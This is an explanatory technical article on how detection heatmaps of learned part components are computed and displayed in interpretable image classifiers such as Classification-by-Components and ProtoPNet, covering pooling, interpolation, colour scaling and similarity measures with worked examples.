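# Detection heatmaps of learned part components in image classifiers

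## What is a learned part component?

A learned part component is a visual pattern, such as a stroke, a beak or a wheel rim, that an image classifier learns in training and then compares with regions of each new image. The classifier bases its decision on which components occur in the image and, in some models, also on which do not. A detection heatmap is a coloured overlay for a single component, warm where the image closely matches the component and cool where it doesn't. These heatmaps are used mostly with models designed to be interpretable, which compute their answers from the same values the heatmaps show. Researchers create post-hoc explanations separately, after the model has been trained.

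A learned part component might depict a short vertical stroke. Given a 28 by 28 pixel grayscale image of a handwritten digit, the model scores how well the component matches at every position, and the scores form a grid called a heatmap. On a 1, the scores are high along the shaft. On a 0, they are probably high in two patches, one on each side, where the curve is nearly vertical. The heatmap shows only where the stroke matches and how well, and does not include a digit label.

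A later stage assigns the label by weighing the components for each class. *Classification-by-Components* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the same digit to introduce its model. A vertical bar and the absence of curved parts are both evidence for a 1, while the serif and the bottom stroke don't count for or against it because many people leave them out.

### Two families of models

The Classification-by-Components network (CBC) takes its name and general design from a theory of human vision. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise an object by dividing its image at deep concavities, where the outline turns sharply inward, into simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He called these volumes geons and estimated that there are about 36. He argued that the visual system can derive them from a few easily detected properties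 of edges, such as curvature and collinearity. The arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves. For example, a mug and a bucket can both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, and differ only in where the handle is attached.

Like Biederman's theory, CBC uses a modest stock of generic parts that many objects share, and it checks the parts found in an image against a plan for each class. But it learns its components from labelled images instead of using geons, and its training objective does not favour geometric shapes such as cylinders over smudges. Versions of CBC that keep only the best match anywhere in the image also discard the spatial relations between parts. Biederman's theory therefore explains why someone might build a classifier this way, but it is not evidence that the learned components are parts in his sense.

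The other family, the prototypical-part networks, began with ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with species labels but no annotation of heads, wings or feet. ProtoPNet compares regions of a new photograph with learned reference patterns called prototypes and adds up the similarities for each species. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for the head of its own species and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores cannot be read as probabilities. CBC instead uses a detection probability, a similarity between 0 and 1 that equals 1 when the features match exactly.

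ProtoPNet has had many successors. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) collects 53 papers on such models from leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024), a revision of CBC, traces the underlying principle to LeNet-5, a 1998 digit recogniser whose final layer measured how similar an input was to a stored model of each class. ProtoPNet's novelty was to make this kind of comparison for parts of an image.

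### Feature extractors and receptive fields

Comparing pixels directly is an unreliable way to find a part, because moving a thin stroke two pixels to the right changes almost every pixel under it, although a person sees the same stroke. Most models therefore first pass the image through a feature extractor, a neural network that is usually convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters at every position. Its output is a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the image around that cell. In ProtoPNet, a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph becomes a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. The model compares a prototype with each cell and enlarges the resulting 49 scores to the size of the photograph to make the heatmap. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same pipeline with the same grid, so the design has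 changed little.

Each cell has a receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence it. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels gives its output a receptive field of 3 by 3, and a second such filter on top widens it to 5 by 5. In one of the digit models of 2019, a two-layer extractor turns the 28 by 28 image into a grid of 22 by 22 cells, each of which depends only on a window of 7 by 7 pixels (28 − 7 + 1 = 22). A deeper extractor that turns an image 224 pixels wide into a grid 7 cells wide has one cell for every 32 pixels of width, but each cell's receptive field is usually much wider than that, so neighbouring fields overlap heavily.

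If the image goes through a feature extractor, the component has to end up in the same feature space before the model can compare the two. One solution is to store the component as a small picture and send it through the same network with the same weights. Engineers call this a Siamese arrangement, a name that goes back to a 1994 network for verifying signatures. In symbols, for an image $x$, a component $\kappa_k$ and an extractor $f$, the model computes

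$$d_k(x) = d\big(f(x), f(\kappa_k)\big) \in [0,1],$$

where $f(x) = f(\kappa_k)$ implies $d_k(x) = 1$. Training adjusts the pixels of the component and the weights of the extractor together.

The requirement applies to features, not pixels. Two patches can look quite different to a person but have the same features, and the detection probability is then 1. This causes much of the later difficulty in interpreting components.

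### Kinds of component

Saralajew and colleagues (2024) define a component as a pattern whose presence or absence contributes to the classification, and which doesn't belong to any one class. A prototype usually does belong to one class. For example, ProtoPNet gives each bird species ten prototypes of its own, and a cardinal's wing prototype is used to identify cardinals. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBC in 2019 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and one of its components served as evidence for both the dalmatian and the giant panda.

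The word "usually" is needed because the distinction is not strict. Several successors of ProtoPNet share prototypes between classes, mainly to reduce duplicates. Some authors also reserve "prototype" for a whole object and use "part-prototype" for a piece of one, though Elhadri and colleagues, who draw that distinction, then use "prototype" for both. A component that can be shared by many classes may also end up representing only one. When the 2019 team gave a CBC ten components for the ten digits, each the size of the whole image, training nearly always produced something close to one digit per class, so the components were effectively prototypes.

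A full-size component covers the whole image. It fits in only one position, so it yields one detection probability and no heatmap. A patch component is smaller and slides over the image, which makes a heatmap possible. It must be at least as large as the extractor's receptive field, since a smaller patch would not fill one cell. For their digit models, Saralajew and colleagues used eight patches, hoping to get four quarter-circles, two diagonals, a horizontal and a vertical. The learned patches resembled strokes, arcs and line endings.

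Components also differ in how the model stores them. An input-space component consists of pixels and can be viewed directly, while a feature-space component is a block of feature values with no image of its own. The ImageNet model used feature-space components, each with 2 by 2 cells and 2,048 values per cell, or 8,192 numbers in total. They were chosen for speed, because training no longer has to run the components through the extractor. To visualize a feature-space component, researchers use the training patch that matches it best, a step known as back-projection.

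A shallow model compares pixels with pixels, while a deep model compares the outputs of a neural feature extractor. This distinction doesn't depend on how the components are stored. A Siamese CBC has components made of pixels, but it is a deep model because the comparison happens after the extractor. The following models recur in the literature on these heatmaps.

| Model | Form of one component | Where the comparison happens | Number of components | Positions per image |
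|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow CBC, digits (2024) | 28 × 28 pixels | in the pixels | 20 | 1 |
| Siamese CBC, digits (2019) | 28 × 28 pixels | after a four-layer network | 9 or 10 | 1 |
| Siamese CBC with patches, digits (2019) | 7 × 7 pixels | after a two-layer network | 8 | 22 × 22 |
| CBC on ImageNet (2019) | 2 × 2 cells of features | after ResNet-50, a standard deep network | 5,000 | 6 × 6 |
| ProtoPNet, birds (2018) | 1 cell of features | after one of several standard deep networks | 2,000 | 7 × 7 |

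Shallow models are more transparent but less accurate. The original CBC design reached 99.3% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with a four-layer extractor and nine or ten components. In 2024, Saralajew and colleagues ran the same design with 20 components and no extractor. It reached 81.8%, and their revised version reached 87.4%. The two experiments differ in more than the extractor, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the extractor adds. Storage is also an obstacle, because one full-size pixel prototype for each of ImageNet's thousand classes would take 150 million parameters, while ResNet-50 has about 26 million in total.

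Researchers disagree about how interpretable the deep models are. Chen and colleagues claimed that ProtoPNet has a level of interpretability that other deep models lack, because comparing the image with prototypes is part of its computation. Saralajew and colleagues replied in 2024 that it is misleading to call any deep model of this kind "interpretable", including their own, and that such models are at most "partially interpretable". This position is more cautious than that of the 2019 CBC paper, which had the same first author, and it seems right. The final step from similarities to a class can be open to inspection, as it is when ProtoPNet adds up its scores, but it remains unclear why the extractor places two patches close together.

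### How detection heatmaps differ from class activation maps

Coloured overlays on photographs are common in machine learning, and most of them are not detection heatmaps. The best known is the class activation map, which shows the places that raise the score of one class. It suits a network that multiplies features by a weight vector for each class and averages over positions. Write $x_i$ for the features in cell $i$, $N$ for the number of cells and $v_c$ for the weights of class $c$. The map and the class score are then

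$$M_c(i) = x_i \cdot v_c, \qquad \text{score}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_c(i).$$

A class activation map is computed for each class without using components, while a detection heatmap is computed for each component without reference to a class. For a single-cell component $w_k$, the heatmap's values are $d(x_i, w_k)$. A warm region on a class activation map raises the score of that class by construction, but a warm region on a detection heatmap may lower a class's score. For example, a component shaped like a closed loop matches the top of a 9 very well, and in a CBC that match can count as evidence against class 1.

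Class activation maps also convey less detail. Chen and colleagues point out that these maps tend to highlight the entire object, so the map for "clay-coloured sparrow" covers most of the bird. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) likewise objects that the map shows where a network is responding but not which finer parts the decision depends on. To address this, it takes an ordinary trained classifier and splits each class's weight vector into a small number of part vectors.

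Learned part components also differ from feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures of what excites one unit of a network. In the usual method, activation maximisation, researchers start from an arbitrary image and alter its pixels step by step until the unit responds strongly. The resulting picture describes only that unit and shows no location in any photograph. An input-space component looks rather similar, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledged in 2019, but it is one of the model's parameters and needs no search after training. Chen and colleagues make a related objection to finding the patches that most excite a filter after training and calling them prototypes, because those patches took no part in the computation and an explanation based on them may not be faithful to it.

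### The component's picture and the map of its response

To learn from a detection heatmap, a reader has to trust the picture of the component and, separately, the map of its response. The picture has to show the pattern that the model actually compares with the image, in a form that a person can recognise. The map has to be warm where the image content produced the match. Elhadri and colleagues similarly separate a prototype's semantics (whether it is relevant and understandable) from its similarity to the matched image part (whether the pairing makes sense to a person). Location is a separate question, because a sensible pairing can still appear in the wrong place on the overlay.

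How easily a reader can check a component and its heatmap depends on the model. In a shallow model with patch components, the component is a set of pixels and each score depends only on the pixels under the patch, so a reader can check both by hand. The Siamese patch model for digits also has visible components, and its receptive field is only 7 by 7 pixels, but its extractor may treat patches that look different as similar. In ProtoPNet and the ImageNet CBC, the component is shown as a crop from a training photograph, and the heatmap is enlarged from 49 or 36 numbers, each of which may depend on a large part of the image.

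## How is a detection heatmap computed and drawn?

To classify an image, the model computes a grid of scores for each component. Drawing a heatmap from this grid involves choosing how to enlarge it and which colours to assign to the scores. These choices can make a weak match look strong.

### From the image to the detection map

The feature extractor turns the image into a feature map $F$ with $H \times W$ cells. It also turns an input-space component $\kappa_k$ into a smaller block of features, $G_k$, with $h \times w$ cells. A feature-space component is already such a block.

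The model then lays the block over the top left corner of the feature map and computes one detection probability from the features underneath. It moves the block one cell to the right, does the same again, and continues row by row until it has tried every position where the block fits. For row $i$ and column $j$, the score is

$$D_k(i,j) = d\big(F[i \ldots i+h-1,\; j \ldots j+w-1],\; G_k\big),$$

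and the grid $D_k$ of all these scores is the detection map of component $k$. It has $(H-h+1) \times (W-w+1)$ cells.

A detection layer slides over the features like an ordinary convolution, but it computes a similarity at each position instead of multiplying a filter by the features and adding up the products. ProtoPNet, for example, starts from the squared distance between a prototype $p$ and the features $z$ of a cell, which equals $\|z\|^2 - 2\, z \cdot p + \|p\|^2$. Computing $z \cdot p$ for every cell is an ordinary convolution, so standard software can compute all the distances quickly.

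Repeating this for every component gives a stack of detection maps. In the ImageNet CBC, a photograph's feature map has 7 by 7 cells and each component has 2 by 2, so each detection map has 6 by 6 cells (7 − 2 + 1 = 6). With 5,000 components, that makes 180,000 detection probabilities per photograph. The extra work hardly slows the model down. Saralajew and colleagues measured 371 images per second for the CBC and 369 for a normal ResNet-50, a difference within the measurement error.

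*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes a shared pipeline for ProtoPNet and two of its successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The model derives a similarity map for each prototype from the feature map and passes the highest score in each map to the classifier. PIP-Net has no stored prototypes to slide across the feature map, so it treats each channel of its processed feature map (one number per cell) as the similarity map of one prototype. The 2024 version of CBC for photographs does the same, with 768 or 2,000 components depending on the extractor.

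Full-size components do not have to be slid across the image. In Prosemble, a software library with its own implementation of CBC, the network reduces the image and each component to one vector each (32 numbers by default), and the model compares these vectors directly.

The following pseudocode puts the steps in order.

```
# compute the stack of detection maps
F = extract(image)                       # H x W cells
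for each component k:
    G = extract(component[k])            # h x w cells; skip if stored as features
    for i = 1 to H - h + 1:
        for j = 1 to W - w + 1:
            stack[i, j, k] = detect(F[i : i+h-1, j : j+w-1], G)

# classify the image
scores = pool(stack)                     # some models keep the whole stack
label  = classify(scores)

# draw the heatmap of component k
map     = stack[:, :, k]                 # taken before pooling
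large   = resize(map, image_height, image_width)
colours = colour_scale(large, low = 0, high = 1)
picture = (1 - a) * image + a * colours  # a is the opacity, from 0 to 1
show(picture, max(map))
```

### Sizes in the digit model

The 2019 patch model for handwritten digits is small enough to check by hand. Its two convolutional layers together reduce the input's height and width by 6 each, as would, for example, a 5 by 5 filter and a 3 by 3 filter.

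| Step | Size | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the image | 22 × 22 cells | 28 − 6 = 22 |
| Features of one component | 1 × 1 cell | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Detection map of one component | 22 × 22 | 22 − 1 + 1 = 22 |
| Stack for 8 components | 22 × 22 × 8 | 3,872 probabilities |
| Stack after max pooling of size 3 | 7 × 7 × 8 | 392 probabilities |

Max pooling replaces each window of a map, here 3 by 3 cells, with the largest value in it. Saralajew and colleagues give the window size and the result but not the stride, the distance the window moves each time. The stride must be 3, because a stride of 2 would give 10 cells per side and a stride of 4 would give 5. The model also cannot have padded the map with extra cells at the edges, because a stride of 3 would then give 8.

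Along each side of the detection map, seven pooling windows of 3 cells cover only 21 of the 22 cells, so the last row and column are dropped. The pooled values therefore ignore the bottom row and rightmost column of pixels, but these are nearly always blank in MNIST, so the loss hardly matters. Each pooled value depends on 9 by 9 pixels, because three neighbouring 7-pixel windows span 9 pixels.

One could therefore draw either of two grids for this model. The 22 by 22 map shows a component's best position to the nearest pixel. The 7 by 7 map is coarser, but it contains the numbers that the classifier uses to choose a class.

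The heatmaps that Saralajew and colleagues published for this model combine all eight components. They multiplied each 7 by 7 detection map by reasoning probabilities, which express how much a class relies on a component being present or absent. They then enlarged the weighted maps to 28 by 28 pixels and added them up. A value of 0.8 in the sum might come from one component or from eight that contribute 0.1 each, and the colour is the same. To see where a single component matches, one has to take its slice of the stack before the weighting.

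The 2019 paper also includes reconstructions, which make the components easier to tell apart. To make one, the researchers started with a black image and painted each 7 by 7 component onto it at every position, with a brightness set by its weighted probability there. The result resembles a digit assembled from strokes and arcs. This method only works for components with pixels of their own. They also rescaled the finished image, so its brightness is not an absolute measure of the match.

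### What pooling keeps and what it discards

Many models pool far more drastically than the digit model. Global max pooling reduces an entire detection map to its largest value,

$$s_k = \max_{i,j} D_k(i,j).$$

For each component, the ImageNet CBC reduces 36 numbers to one, and ProtoPNet reduces 49 to one. Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining number as how strongly a part is present in *some* patch of the image.

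The pooled score contains no information about which patch matched best or how many patches matched. The vertical-stroke component matches a 0 in two places and a 1 in only one, but it gets the same pooled score on both if its best matches are equally good. The heatmap therefore has to come from the stack before pooling, which is how Chen and colleagues draw theirs.

A heatmap from such a model also shows matches that the classifier did not use. On the 0, the map has two warm patches, but only the single best cell determines the component's score. Erasing the weaker stroke would not change the score, as long as the features at the stronger stroke stayed the same. The map correctly shows that both places match the component, but it is a mistake to read both as evidence for the model's answer.

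Global max pooling is better suited to checking that a component is absent, because the maximum is low only if no position matches well. In 2024, Saralajew and colleagues used a shallow CBC that slid patches of 7 by 7 pixels over images of digits and kept each component's maximum. They found that the model had learned two descriptions of a seven, one for the American seven and one for the European seven with a bar through the stem. Both rely partly on the absence of curves or circles.

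The same model has a component for the bar, which the researchers describe as detecting the cross in the middle of the seven. But the pooled score would be just as high if the cross were at the bottom. The researchers got "in the middle" from images with the active components marked on them, and drawing those marks requires the map before pooling. They list integrating spatial knowledge, to avoid global max pooling, as future work.

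The 2019 digit model partly avoids the problem because it keeps the 7 by 7 grid and applies its reasoning at each position. ProtoPool instead scores a prototype by the maximum of its map minus the mean, as Schlinge and colleagues explain. Suppose a map of 49 cells has one value of 0.9 and is 0.1 elsewhere. The mean is about 0.12 and the score about 0.78. If every cell is 0.9, the score is 0. The score favors a match confined to one place, but it doesn't record the location.

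### Enlarging the map

A 7 by 7 map has 49 scores, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so there is one score for about every thousand pixels. Interpolation fills in the values between the scores for display, but adds no information about the image.

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, draws each score as a flat square 32 pixels wide, which looks crude but shows how coarse the underlying map is. Linear interpolation blends neighbouring scores, so halfway between 0.2 and 0.8 the heatmap shows 0.5, although the model computed no score there. Cubic interpolation gives even smoother contours. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) uses it to draw the maps of ProtoTree, a successor of ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

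Cubic interpolation can also produce impossible values. A common version calculates the midpoint of four neighbouring scores with the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. For the scores 0, 1, 1 and 0, the midpoint is 18/16 = 1.125, which cannot be a probability. Clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 before colouring them fixes this. Linear interpolation doesn't need clipping because it never leaves the range of the original scores.

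The rounded edge of a hot spot over a bird's head thus comes from the interpolation and is not an outline of the head computed by the model. Enlarging the map can also put the hot spot in the wrong place. In one example in *Sanity checks*, removing the pixels with the highest values in the enlarged map had little to no effect on the similarity score.

Some methods therefore use the receptive fields when they enlarge the map. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) starts with an image-sized map of zeros and fills it in using the region of pixels that belongs to each score. *Few-shot 1/a Anomalies Feedback* (2023), which deals with damage in photographs, spreads each score over its receptive field as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped bump. Both methods reflect how the extractor works more closely than plain stretching does, but neither computes more scores.

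Smoothing a finished heatmap can greatly affect its measured accuracy. An example comes from anomaly detection, where heatmaps mark defects instead of parts. *Flow Mismatching* (2026) compares many smoothing settings on the same raw heatmaps. On MVTec-AD, a standard set of photographs of industrial products, smoothing with the default setting raised average precision for finding defective pixels from 39.5% to 67.4%. On a second dataset, VisA, smoothing raised it from 27.3% to 40.1%.

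Smoothing made those heatmaps more accurate, so it doesn't necessarily distort them. In that method it also affects the score for the whole image, whereas drawing a component's heatmap doesn't change the classifier's answer. The numbers are still some reason for caution when comparing two models' heatmaps if researchers drew them in different ways, because part of the difference may come from the drawing.

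### Colour scales and boxes

The last step assigns colours to the numbers. For their 2019 heatmaps, Saralajew and colleagues used JET, a common colour scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red, with blue for a probability of 0 and red for 1. When the ends are fixed like this, a colour stands for the same value in every heatmap, but weak patterns disappear. A map with values between 0.02 and 0.2 is blue nearly everywhere, even if the values form a clear shape.

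Dividing each map by its own maximum makes weak patterns visible but hides how strongly the component was detected. If two maps have the same pattern but one peaks at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, they look identical after the division, although the model gives the component a 95% chance of being present in one image and 5% in the other. Rescaling each map so that its minimum is blue and its maximum is red can also exaggerate small differences. If a map's values all lie between 0.90 and 0.95, the component matches the entire image but appears to match only one spot.

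Scaling to the maximum is reasonable when only relative values matter. In the 2019 digit model, each class has 49 weights that add up to 1 and express how much each position counts. Saralajew and colleagues divided these by the largest weight before overlaying them, so the most important position had a value of 1. If all the weights are equal, each is 1/49, or about 0.02, and becomes 1 after the division, which is fair because no position matters more than another. A detection probability of 0.02, however, means that the component is probably absent, and the scaling would hide this.

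ProtoPNet's scores are not probabilities, so a range of 0 to 1 does not suit them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against one prototype and the wing scores 4.392 against another. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, the head and the wing are equally red, and only the printed scores show the difference. Using the same range for both maps would make the difference visible in the colors. *Few-shot 1/a Anomalies Feedback* also calls for a unified display range in heatmaps of damage.

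Boxes are a popular alternative to colours. To show what a prototype looks like, Chen and colleagues enlarge its map for a training image and draw the smallest rectangle around all pixels at or above the map's 95th percentile. They also draw a box around the best-matching patch of a test image. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. Because the percentile is computed from the map itself, the rule produces a box even when the part is missing. The box can also mislead when a prototype has two good matches. A vertical stroke matches both sides of a 0, so the smallest rectangle around them includes the empty middle.

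A fixed threshold, such as 0.5, produces no box if nothing in the image matches well enough. The choice of threshold depends on how quickly the detection probability falls as the features become less similar. The table compares the rules on three maps. The first two have a single peak and are close to 0 elsewhere.

| Display rule | Peak of 0.95 | Peak of 0.05 | Between 0.90 and 0.95 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
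| Fixed scale from 0 to 1 | red spot | blue throughout | red throughout |
| Divided by its own maximum | red spot | red spot | red throughout |
| Stretched from its own minimum to its own maximum | red spot | red spot | blue to red |
| Box around the top 5% | box | box | box |
| Box around values of at least 0.5 | box | no box | box around the whole image |

The colours can also mislead. JET is brightest around cyan and yellow, so a viewer may see edges in a map whose values change smoothly. When the heatmap is partly transparent, the photograph underneath shifts the colours, so the same score looks different over a dark wing and a bright sky. For detection probabilities, a fixed scale from 0 to 1 with the peak value printed next to the picture is the safest default. A second picture scaled to its own maximum can bring out a pattern that is too faint to see, provided the caption gives the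 actual range.

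## How does the similarity measure change the map?

Two models with the same extractor and the same components can produce different heatmaps if they use different formulas to calculate the similarity between image and component. Some formulas only change how quickly the colours fade around a good match, while others change which position matches best.

CBC requires the similarity to stay between 0 and 1 and to equal 1 for identical features. These conditions don't fix how fast the similarity falls as features move apart, and they allow different features to score 1 too. A function that always returns 1 would qualify, but its heatmaps would be solid red. In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues suggested either an exponential of the squared Euclidean distance or the cosine similarity with suitable handling of negative values. They used the cosine similarity in their experiments and left the search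 for better functions to later work.

### Exponentials and logarithms of distance

The Euclidean distance $d$ between two lists of features is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The revised CBC of 2024 converts it into a detection probability with

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where the temperature $\sigma$ sets how fast the probability falls. A common variant uses $d^2$ in place of $d$. ProtoPNet's score is also based on distance, but uses a logarithm:

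$$s = \log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when $d = 0$. The table applies these formulas to three patches at squared distances of 0, 1 and 4 from a component.

| Formula | $d^2 = 0$ | $d^2 = 1$ | $d^2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-d^2/\sigma)$, $\sigma = 1$ | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| $\exp(-d^2/\sigma)$, $\sigma = 4$ | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
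| $\exp(-d/\sigma)$, $\sigma = 1$ | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | 9.21 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so the hottest cell stays where it is, but the contrast differs a lot. On a fixed colour scale from 0 to 1, the patch at squared distance 4 is almost invisible when $\sigma = 1$. When $\sigma = 4$, it is as warm as the patch at squared distance 1 is when $\sigma = 1$. A threshold of 0.5 keeps patches with squared distances up to $\sigma \ln 2$, or about $0.69\,\sigma$, so a box drawn with this threshold grows with $\sigma$. ProtoPNet's box around the top 5% depends only on the ranking and would barely change.

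ProtoPNet's formula has a very sharp peak. At a distance of 0.1, the score has dropped from 9.21 to 4.61, while an exponential of the squared distance with $\sigma = 1$ is still at 0.99. The clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954 against its own species' prototype and 1.447 against the Brewer's sparrow's. If $\varepsilon$ was 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. The exponential would have given 0.98 and 0.74, so on a fixed scale the head would look warm on both maps.

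ProtoPNet's score has a maximum of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant unrelated to the image. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a perfect match would score 4.61 instead of 9.21. As the match gets worse, the score approaches 0 but never reaches it.

Squaring the distance changes the shape of a hot spot. With $\sigma = 1$, a patch at distance 0.5 scores 0.78 with the squared distance and 0.61 with the plain one, but a patch at distance 2 scores 0.02 with the squared distance and 0.14 with the plain one. Squared distances therefore tend to give hot spots with a flat top and a steep edge, while plain distances give a narrow peak that fades slowly.

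In the 2024 experiments on handwritten digits, squared distances also gave higher accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained a shallow CBC with a separate temperature for each component and got 77.6% with plain distances and 87.4% with squared ones. When all components shared one temperature, accuracy was 82.6% with plain distances and 86.6% with squared ones.

Plain distances make it easy to bound how much a map can change. If the features in a cell shift by a vector of length $e$, their distance to the component changes by at most $e$, by the triangle inequality. The new detection probability is then between $\exp(-e/\sigma)$ and $\exp(e/\sigma)$ times the old one. For a shift of 0.1, the probability can change by at most about 10% when $\sigma = 1$, but it can rise or fall by a factor of 2.7 when $\sigma = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature $\sigma$ therefore makes a map more selective but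 less stable. With squared distances, the possible change also grows with the original distance $d$, because $(d+e)^2 - d^2 = 2de + e^2$.

### Direction and length

The cosine similarity compares only the directions of two feature vectors. For image features $z$ and component features $p$, it is

$$\cos(z,p) = \frac{z \cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in $z$ changes nothing. In a shallow model that compares pixels, a faint grey stroke would therefore match as well as a bright white one of the same shape. An entirely black patch has length 0, so its cosine is undefined and the software needs a special rule for it.

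Suppose a component has the features (1, 0), and the model compares it with two patches whose features are (0.1, 0) and (1, 0.5).

| Measure | Patch (0.1, 0) | Patch (1, 0.5) | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.89 | (0.1, 0) |
| Euclidean distance | 0.90 | 0.50 | (1, 0.5) |
| $\exp(-d^2)$ | 0.44 | 0.78 | (1, 0.5) |
| Dot product | 0.10 | 1.00 | (1, 0.5) |

The patch (0.1, 0) has the higher cosine similarity because it has exactly the component's direction, although its features are ten times weaker. The patch (1, 0.5) is closer by Euclidean distance. If the two patches came from different places in one photograph, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance would move the hottest point of the heatmap from the first patch to the second, and changing the colour scale could not move it back.

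The disagreement disappears if the model first scales all feature vectors to length 1. In that case

$$\|z-p\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(z,p),$$

so the smallest distance always goes with the largest cosine. What remains is a difference in contrast, as in the first table.

CBC needs values between 0 and 1, so Saralajew and colleagues passed the cosine through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. A component at right angles to the image features and one pointing the opposite way therefore both score 0, meaning absent. In their ImageNet model this step probably had no effect, because a ResNet-50 normally ends in a ReLU and its features are never negative. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine, and their cosine can be high even when they are quite different. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6. A map from such a model can therefore show moderate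 values in places that have little in common with the component.

The two measures also behave differently on unfamiliar images. An exponential of the distance falls towards 0 when the features are far from the component in any direction, but the cosine can still be 1 when the feature vector is far too long. Saralajew and colleagues use this property of the exponential to explain why many of these networks are good at detecting images unlike their training data.

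The dot product $z \cdot p$ doesn't divide by the lengths, so strong features raise the score. It has no upper limit and doesn't peak at an exact match. For example, (3, 0) scores 3 against the component (1, 0), which scores only 1 against itself. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that divides the dot product by the square root of the number of features, which keeps the scores in a more convenient range but doesn't bound them.

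Published labels for a model's similarity measure are unreliable, so readers need to look up the formula itself to interpret a heatmap. Li and colleagues list PIP-Net under cosine similarity, while Saralajew and colleagues list it under the dot product with a softmax. LucidPPN, a model with separate prototypes for colour and texture, appears as "Euclidean" in one of their tables and as a dot product in the other.

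### Competition between components

PIP-Net converts the scores in each cell with a softmax across its prototypes. If prototype $k$ has the raw score $a_k$, its value on the map is

$$P_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The values of all components in a cell add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If a model has two components with raw scores of 2 and 0 in a cell, the first component's value is 0.88. If the second component's score rises to 2 while the first stays at 2, the first component's value drops to 0.50. Its heatmap becomes much cooler at this position, although the component matches the image as well as before.

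A cool cell can therefore mean that the component matches badly or that another component matches about as well. For example, if a model learns the same beak component twice, each copy gets at most 0.5 on every beak. A high value doesn't guarantee a good match either, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Raw scores of −8 and −10 give the first component 0.88, just as 2 and 0 did.

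The effect also depends on the number of components. In a model with two components, one reaches 0.9 when its raw score is 2.2 higher than the other's. With 768 components, the number in one version of the 2024 CBC for photographs, its raw score must be about 8.8 higher than all the others, assuming the others are tied.

This CBC uses PIP-Net's softmax instead of an exponential of the distance. The softmax values lie between 0 and 1, but they don't strictly meet CBC's own requirement, because a softmax of finite scores never reaches 1. Even an exact match doesn't guarantee a high value, because the value also depends on the other components' scores. The softmax is therefore better understood as measuring how well a component fits a cell compared with the other components, not whether the component is present.

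ProtoPool's focal similarity scores each component separately, as the maximum of its map minus the mean. The model computes this score after the map, so it doesn't change a finished heatmap. It can still affect the maps during training, because a component that matches everywhere scores near 0 and has to become more selective to be useful. This should make the hot spots narrower.

### Components that match a range of features

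The measures so far compare the image with a single point in feature space. A tangent distance compares it with a flat surface through that point. The component consists of a point $w$ and a few directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $W$, along which features may vary at no cost. If these directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the nearest point of the surface to $x$ is $w + WW^{\mathsf T}(x-w)$, and the distance is

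$$d_T(x) = \big\|(I - WW^{\mathsf T})(x - w)\big\|.$$

To compute the tangent distance, the model takes the difference between the image and the component, removes the part along the permitted directions and measures what is left. If the component (1, 0) has the permitted direction (0, 1), the patch (1, 0.5) is at tangent distance 0 and gets a detection probability of 1. The patch (0.1, 0) is still 0.9 away.

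For images, the directions can approximate small changes such as a slight rotation. In the patch model that learned two ways of writing a seven, Saralajew and colleagues gave each 7 by 7 component four such directions. At the same temperature, adding directions can raise the scores in a map but not lower them, because the tangent distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance to $w$. The picture of $w$ also describes the component less completely, since it shows only one of the patterns that score 1.

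Using the tangent distance, with 12 directions for each full-size component, raised the accuracy of the shallow CBC for digits from 87.4% to 95.9%. It also increased the size of each component from 784 numbers to 13 × 784 = 10,192.

The surface extends without limit, so a patch can be far from $w$ along a permitted direction and still match perfectly. Saralajew and colleagues describe a restricted version that allows free movement only up to a distance $\gamma$ from $w$. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the patch (1, 0.5) would be at distance 0.2 instead of 0.

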